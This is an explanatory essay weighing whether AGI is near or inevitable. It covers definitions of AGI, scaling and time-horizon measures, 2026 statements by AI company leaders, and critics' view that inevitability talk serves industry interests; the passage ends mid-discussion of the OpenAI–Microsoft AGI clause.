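# Whether AGI Is Near and Inevitable: Industry Claims and the Limits on AI Growth

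## What is being claimed when AGI is called near or inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg came up with it independently a few years later and went on to co-found DeepMind, which in 2010 became the first company to make AGI a business goal. Kahn (2026), who traces this history in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, notes that public discussion often confuses AGI with superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people at almost all intellectual tasks.

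Several company leaders now expect AGI within a few years, and some speak as if nobody could prevent it. Critics say such talk helps the companies raise money and keep regulators away.

### Three separate claims

The imminence claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years. The inevitability claim is that AGI will arrive whatever people decide. The framing claim is that the AI industry's interests shape talk of imminent or inevitable AGI, and that this talk serves those interests. People often argue for one of these claims and think they have established another.

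Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Only the imminence claim would be true if a company completed AGI in 2029, governments could have banned the last training runs but chose not to, and the company's forecasts had been sober and had brought it no advantage. Only the inevitability claim would be true if AGI arrived in 2090, long after the industry had stopped talking about it, and researchers elsewhere had carried on each time another country banned the work. Only the framing claim would be true if companies talked up AGI to attract capital, but their methods stopped producing progress and governments easily closed the remaining projects.

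The framing claim is about the people predicting AGI, so it cannot settle whether their prediction is right. People who profit from a prediction may still be right, but their interest is a good reason to look at another forecast.

People combine these claims in different ways. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, rejects both imminence and inevitability. When some company leaders announced in the summer of 2026 that the "singularity" had come (roughly, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow), Marcus answered that it would not come this decade. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he added that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and fail to do so mainly out of greed. Somebody who thinks AGI is two years away and campaigns for a ban accepts imminence but has to reject inevitability,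 because a ban would be pointless if AGI were inevitable.

### The same system, different verdicts

Whether AGI is near depends a good deal on what counts as AGI. OpenAI defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The yardstick here is the economy. (OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a cruder one, $100 billion in profits.)

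*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an AI has the range and depth of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to identify ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

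The claim that made headlines in March 2026 set a much lower bar for AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that he qualified this. He said the company might be a simple app that went viral and soon folded, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

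An AI agent that launches such an app would pass Huang's test. It would fail OpenAI's, because launching one app is far from doing most of the world's paid work, and it would fail the Hendrycks test if it could not retain what it learned from one day to the next. The two stricter definitions can also give different results. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how, so an AI could score 100% on their test and still be unable to work as a surgeon or a tax lawyer. An AI that did most paid work very well could also lose marks on the test for poor hearing.

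Even people who accept the same definition of AGI can disagree about how to calculate partial scores. GPT-5's 57% is a plain sum of its scores on the ten abilities, so strength in mathematics makes up for a missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and it varies how heavily the weak abilities count. A geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) would put GPT-5 at zero because of its missing memory. The memory gap persisted after 2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI still struggled to learn from experience.

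Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper checked this claim against five families of definition. The claim held under the family based on task performance, failed under three others, and could not be judged under the economic family without data on how much human labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the definitions clearly give different results.

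OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. Elsewhere on its website, it describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning economic value. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "a very sloppy term". A predicted date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

### How developers build and run a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers pass billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months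 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower data and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

Using the finished model is called inference. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing per question but improves results on hard ones.

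Compute is the computing power used for training, inference, and research experiments. Scaling means improving models by using more compute and data. For most of the past decade, it meant larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, though larger training runs still help.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If researchers find a method that reaches last year's level with half the compute, they can train twice as many models of that level on the chips they already own. One method that can reduce the compute needed is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a model in this way for about $10,000, a figure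 that excludes the cost of pre-training the student and developing the teacher. Distillation makes it cheaper to imitate a leading system, but developing one from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Time horizon

The time horizon is the measure that comes up most often in arguments about whether AGI is near. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty,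 not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor over each equal period. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks and this length doubles every four months. It could do eight-hour tasks after one year, 64-hour tasks after two years, and 512-hour tasks, about thirteen working weeks, after three years. If the length instead grew by one hour every four months, it would reach only ten hours after three years. Both patterns would reach two hours after the first four months, so they would look the same at that point.

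The newsletter Understanding AI tracks the measured rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a factor of about 1,440, or between ten and eleven doublings.

Those numbers are uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to show where it would fail. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

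However, increasing task length by the same multiple may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for work that people rely on. That is fair, although the figure describes success across tasks rather than the odds on each one. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

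The more serious weakness, which METR acknowledges, is that the tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the human completion times come from people who are more like new hires than people who know the project. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this, together with a small and unrepresentative group of human testers, makes the graph almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because agents have also improved on real work, though from a much lower level. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. This suggests that OpenAI's agents had a 50% success rate on tasks of roughly a few hours, when METR's test had already put a model from early in the year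 at half a day. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such workplace figures and the extrapolated charts is widening.

METR has since changed its test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

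### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It compares the benchmarks through models that have taken several of them, much as an examiner can compare two exams through the students who sat both. The formula gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

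expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of about 145. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the gentle slope and from 25% to 72% on the steep one.

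The ECI scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so "doubling" an ECI score has no meaning, and a straight line on an ECI chart is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. The index covers far more kinds of task than METR's set, but it uses only benchmark scores. It is therefore subject to what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that models often perform better in tests than in use. Because the index is a single number, gains in coding can also mask a weakness such as the lack of long-term memory.

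Neither scale has a threshold for AGI. Anyone who extends one of these trend lines to predict when AGI will arrive has to assume what horizon or score would be enough, and that depends on how they define AGI.

### Slowing, stalling and stopping

Many objections to the claim that AGI is near concern bottlenecks, inputs whose shortage limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. The usual candidates are electricity, chips and money. A bottleneck's effect on progress can vary greatly, as the earlier example helps show. In that example, the length of tasks the AI could do doubled every four months, reaching 512 hours at the end of year three.

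Progress slows if each doubling takes eight months instead of four after the first year. The AI then reaches 512-hour tasks at the end of year five. Progress stalls if it halts for two years after the first year and then resumes at the old pace, which leads to the same date. If progress stops after the first year, the AI remains at eight-hour tasks.

A queue for grid connections, for example, is enough to slow AI growth, and losing a source of supply that takes years to replace could stall it. Stopping it would require either a limit that no amount of money, time or ingenuity could overcome, or a decision that people continue to enforce. Evidence for a bottleneck is usually evidence for delay. It counts against the claim that AGI is near if the delay is long enough, but not against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Likewise, showing that no government could halt AI development would not show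 that AGI is near.

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. If progress does plateau, it could take years to find out whether the plateau is temporary or permanent.

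## The case that AGI is close

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly argue from a trend. AI has grown steadily more capable as developers used more compute and better methods. They say both can keep advancing at roughly the recent pace for some years and that AI has begun to speed up its own development, so the gap between today's models and AGI will close soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made this argument in the most detail.

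### Capability has risen with compute

In Patel's February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei restated a hypothesis he first wrote down in 2017. He thinks that clever new techniques matter little and that the important factors are the amount of compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that still works at enormous scale.

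Amodei's main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web text and developed abilities that nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression. Developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Amodei expects this broader training, too, to produce skills that carry over to work outside the training set. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years.

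He told Patel that performance in reinforcement learning is log-linear in the length of training, so each tenfold increase in training produces about the same gain. The argument therefore depends heavily on growing inputs. For example, if each tenfold increase adds ten points to a test score, the score rises by ten points a year when developers manage one increase every year, but only five when each increase takes two years.

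Amodei also admits it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words of training text when people need far fewer. He guesses that the difference doesn't matter, because training from scratch has to do some of the work that evolution has already done for the human brain.

### The inputs can keep growing for some years

In testimony to the US Senate, Amodei (2023) estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. Together, the growth rates he gave for these three factors amount to a sixfold to twentyfold increase in power each year.

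A group at Google DeepMind that includes Shane Legg has made a similar calculation with newer figures. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and that algorithms become three times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Three more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by a thousand. Developers are still scaling up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips.

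Spending may not keep growing 2.5-fold a year, but Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Tasks that only the richest companies can now afford would become routine, although cheaper compute would not create abilities that no model has at any price.

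The same researchers are much less sure how effective compute turns into capability. They think capability could grow exponentially, linearly, or anywhere in between, and that current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade. The argument therefore has stronger support for the growth of inputs than for the growth of capability, where it assumes that past gains will continue.

### AI has begun to speed up its own development

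In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the development of better ones. In February Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why no company with the best coding model had pulled ahead of its rivals. Amodei answered that 5% had been too small to notice and that the effect was only now becoming one of several factors that mattered. In a passage of his January essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously.

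By September, Amodei (2026) was more emphatic, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

Anthropic's most quoted evidence is about how much code it produces, which is a poor guide to how fast AI research is going. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that this shows only that the technology is helpful. Amodei had already made a similar point to Patel, calling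 the share of code written by AI "a very weak criterion" and saying that it had reached 90% at Anthropic when he put the overall speed-up at only 15–20%.

### The capability evidence of 2026

The best evidence that models have kept improving comes from mathematics. In February Altman cited a set of ten research-level problems without published proofs, seven of which an OpenAI model had solved. By November AI was settling some of the most famous mathematical questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Anthropic also proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic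 relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science.

Genewein and colleagues also cite an OpenAI system's proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They cite another AI-assisted project that produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

These results make it hard to maintain that language models only rearrange what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence about work outside mathematics, because a program can check a formal proof and few jobs offer anything similar. With automatic checking, a model can try thousands of approaches, discard the failures and learn from the successes without a person judging each attempt.

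AI comes closest to AGI in software work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how AI agents translated Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into the programming language Rust. The agents translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. OpenAI's models also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine, then confirmed them and drafted repairs. In both projects, the agents could test their work by checking whether the translated program behaved like the original or whether an attack succeeded.

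Building new software from a vague idea is a better test of general ability, but the evidence is thinner. Mowshowitz reports that Eli Tyre spent 70 hours at the screen over two months building software with Claude. Claude estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 7,000 hours and cost $500,000. The hundredfold saving in time is Claude's own estimate, and Tyre might never have commissioned 7,000 hours of programming anyway.

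The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 addresses a separate doubt about whether models can handle new situations. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

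That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The standard figures are fairer to compare with March's. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months is very fast, and it is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot cope with novelty. It does not show that they can cope with a new workplace, where they cannot start over and may need months to learn whether a decision was right.

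### What the models still lack

The gap mentioned most often is learning on the job. Patel gave his video editors as an example. Over several months, an editor learns what Patel and his audience like and becomes far more useful. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but Patel has no comparable way to help it improve.

Amodei gave three answers. First, he said a coding agent can read a whole codebase into its context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and so pick up in minutes what a new engineer learns in months. Second, a context window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) already holds as much text as a person reads in days or weeks, and he regards making it longer as an engineering problem. Third, he saw a good chance that within a year or two developers would solve continual learning, in which a single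 model keeps learning as it works. Patel accepted little of this. He objected that programmers write down most of what a newcomer needs to know, and he was not sure how many other jobs have such a record.

By September Brockman had a more practical reply. OpenAI had once expected to need very long contexts, but letting a model keep notes in a scratchpad had worked far better than seemed reasonable. He thought it didn't matter whether memory was in the model's weights or in a file, as long as the system adapted to the user. That seems right as a matter of definition. But notes help most with things a worker can put into words, and a good editor's sense of timing may not be one of them. In August the philosopher Nick Bostrom still compared using AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week reported. The memory tests of 2025 and July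 2026 support that comparison.

The other gap is work whose results are hard to check. Amodei's examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He said Anthropic already saw skills carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. He was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path, but this was his one fundamental technical doubt.

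Models' weakness at fiction suggests that the doubt was reasonable. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that AIs remained "remarkably bad" at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper had been giving models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asking for the next part. They wrote better when she asked them to predict the text than when she asked them to write it, because asking them to write brought out all their usual mannerisms. METR's finding that models could not design a useful new AI evaluation is a bigger problem for the argument, since designing evaluations is part of AI research. If judgement of this kind lags well behind coding, AI will speed up its own development by less than the coding results suggest.

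None of this rules out AGI by 2030. But some of what AI systems still lack differs in kind from writing proofs and programs, so the trend in those tasks cannot show when developers will close the gap.

### What company leaders said in 2026

Amodei avoids the term AGI and talks of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic says such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability, be able to use any interface available to people who work on computers, and have some means of acting on the physical world. In February he gave 90% odds of reaching this within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan and half to his doubt about tasks whose results can't be checked. Later in the same interview he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%". He called his better-known forecast of one to three years "more like a 50/50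 thing". He also said that AGI had not arrived.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he stood by a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). In February he questioned whether current designs could reach AGI. In May he spoke of "the foothills of singularity" and, as NDTV reported, estimated that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. That estimate is close to what a 50% chance by 2030 already implied, though it made bigger headlines.

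Brockman sounded surer in the spring, when he said OpenAI was "70 to 80% there" and that it was "extremely clear" AGI would come within a couple of years. The AGI he described to R&D World's readers would still be "jagged", brilliant at some things and poor at others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In April, in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the debate over how far text-based models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI". By September he was calling AGI "this blurry thing" and saying that the single moment everyone would recognise had not materialised.

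Altman's statements are harder to pin down. Early in the year he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be "only a couple of years away", and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* called this the summit's most aggressive timeline. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) reported that he meant systems that would eventually outdo chief executives at running companies and the best scientists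 at research. He gave no probability for the prediction and, according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), added, "We could be wrong".

In July Altman went further: "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that he imagines a gradual change during which daily life still feels normal, so people could take almost any new AI ability as a further sign of it. This claim is very hard to test. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) covers an Amazon conference at the start of December where Altman spoke. He said there that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help discover new science, according to *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

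Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in July that "We are in the Singularity", but he did not define the term or give a probability. News reports still attribute to him a forecast of AGI "within two years", which dates from 2024. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had arrived, by his own easily met definition, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

### Who also calls it inevitable

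Most of these statements are about whether AGI is near, not whether it is inevitable. When Brockman says that text models will "go to AGI", he means that the method will work, which leaves open whether governments could stop companies from using it.

Amodei came closest to claiming that AGI is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In Davos that month, Hassabis said he would prefer a slightly slower pace. Amodei agreed that more time would be better but said his company could not simply slow down, because geopolitical rivals were building the same technology.

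By September Amodei was arguing that companies and governments could slow down and had to. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman agreed and that Musk replied "Dario is right". Altman had already told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. People who thought no one could control the timetable would have no reason to say this. But Amodei's plan would not halt training, and he hopes it might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Someone can support that plan and still believe that AGI will come whatever people decide.

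## The case that inevitability is an industry framing

Critics of the AI companies argue that people in the industry describe AGI as close and unstoppable because doing so helps them raise money, win help from governments and discourage anyone who might want to stop them.

### What the critics argue

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the tech industry, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate. He reasoned that people are bad at cooperating on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it and the data centres should go ahead. AI Now complains that AGI's promoters only have to assert that it will change everything, while those who promoted earlier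 technical fixes for social problems at least had to explain how the fixes would work.

Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He writes that such a theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointments, a better future that believers can reach by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation, and he thinks AGI has just about all of these. When GPT-5 fell short of expectations in the summer of 2025, believers postponed their predicted dates for AGI rather than take the disappointment as evidence against AGI or against reaching it with language models. Heaven grants that the analogy is imperfect and that many believers have produced remarkable work.

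GPT-5 turned out to be a poor example, because a careful forecaster also postpones a predicted date after a disappointment, and about fifteen months later AI was settling famous mathematical conjectures. Heaven makes a stronger point when he complains that nobody can debunk an idea whose definition keeps shifting.

Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, attacks the concept of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), which introduced an earlier version, Mueller finds three fallacies in stories of AI catastrophe: that a machine could have humanlike general intelligence, that it would have humanlike desires and an urge to preserve itself, and that superior calculating ability would give it power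 over the world.

The objections about desires and power count against scenarios in which AI takes over, but not against AGI itself, since a machine without desires could still do most paid work. The objection to general intelligence does bear on whether AGI is coming, but its strength depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it by what a system can do, so a collection of separate skills would qualify.

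James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the most political version of the case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He writes that when company leaders who warn about their own technology say that nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". These leaders, he says, cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires a great deal of capital, little regulation and concentrated authority.

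O'Sullivan also argues that the usual forecast of five to twenty years serves a purpose, because it is near enough to justify investment now but delays accountability. This argument fits many older forecasts better than recent ones. Hassabis's estimate of 2029 or 2030, for example, is soon enough that he could be held accountable if he is wrong.

### How Altman and Amodei write about the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for the inevitability framing in industry leaders' own words. Barkett closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (ten times as long). Barkett treats both as "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term scholars first used for the visions of a desirable technological future that governments promote, and finds the same four rhetorical operations in each.

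Barkett calls one of them self-exemption, in which the writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan, the end of most cancer and a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy. Barkett argues that this isn't ordinary hedging, because a hedge should narrow the claims that follow and Amodei's are still sweeping.

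Teleological naturalisation means presenting a human choice as the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that already exists, so the reader loses sight of the companies and investors who chose it.

A writer using qualified acknowledgement admits a problem and immediately explains it away. Altman gives the loss of jobs a single paragraph, writing, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Amodei is more thorough and lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett thinks the list mostly serves to make Amodei's later predictions look calculated.

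A writer using implicit indispensability makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Amodei ends his essay with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real". According to Barkett, "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company in both essays, and neither writer mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

The operations are easy to recognise once Barkett has pointed them out, but the evidence that Altman and Amodei present AGI as inevitable is weaker than the rest. The path Altman describes requires "human will", which people could withhold. The passage Barkett quotes from Amodei is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei qualifies it with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei's January 2026 remark about an "inevitable" rite of passage would have been better evidence.

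Barkett also compares Altman and Amodei only with each other. He attributes their shared style partly to the position of their companies, and similar essays by people with nothing to sell would help test that. An appeal from a cancer charity, for example, might well contain all four operations. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the resemblance, and does not argue that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean.

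### How the prediction could pay

The prediction that AGI is inevitable benefits AI companies most directly by helping them raise capital. O'Sullivan argues that investors may stop applying the usual tests of whether a business can support itself if they believe it is building humanity's last invention. AI Now adds that the prediction favours companies that already control compute and data, because it assumes that AGI will come from more of both.

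Saying that AGI is near can also help a company hire. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive said that the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm, if AGI were further off, and that there would be little point if it were closer. The executive is anonymous and may have been half joking, but the remark describes a non-technical reason for choosing a date.

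Talk of AGI could weaken regulation by drawing attention to distant harms. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, worries that lobbying about AI killing everyone distracts policymakers from inequality. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence an "accountability sink" because discussion of what AI might decide to do one day displaces discussion of what its makers are choosing to do now.

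O'Sullivan's evidence for this is mixed. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, and a British taskforce set up to study extreme risks. But the order required the leading companies to share technical information with the government and show that their models were safe, which they seem unlikely to have wanted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. O'Sullivan also concedes that the European Union's AI Act is meant to address present harms.

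The prediction could also weaken regulation by making people give up. Law says that when companies frame something as inevitable, people doubt "whether they have the capacity" to resist as well as whether they should. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that alarmists inside the industry want this, so that the public stops asking whether to build AI and asks only how. Of the critics' arguments, this one concerns inevitability most directly, because people who might act on a forecast that AGI is near have little reason to do so if they believe nobody can prevent it.

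Critics also connect the inevitability framing to subsidies and data centres. When Altman promoted a deal with Nvidia for at least ten gigawatts of computing capacity, he said that without such construction people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education. AI Now says that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. O'Sullivan objects that this arrangement lets private investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come but leaves the public with much of the cost if they don't.

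AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. This shows that a government can spend heavily on AI promises that are not fulfilled, though the technology behind those promises was far weaker than today's.

### The contract that put a price on AGI

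In *The Myth of AGI* (Tech Policy Press), Hanna and Bender say that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it. The best example is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026) traces its changing terms in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had an interest in declaring AGI, which could free it from its largest backer, while Microsoft had an interest in disputing the declaration to protect its investment.

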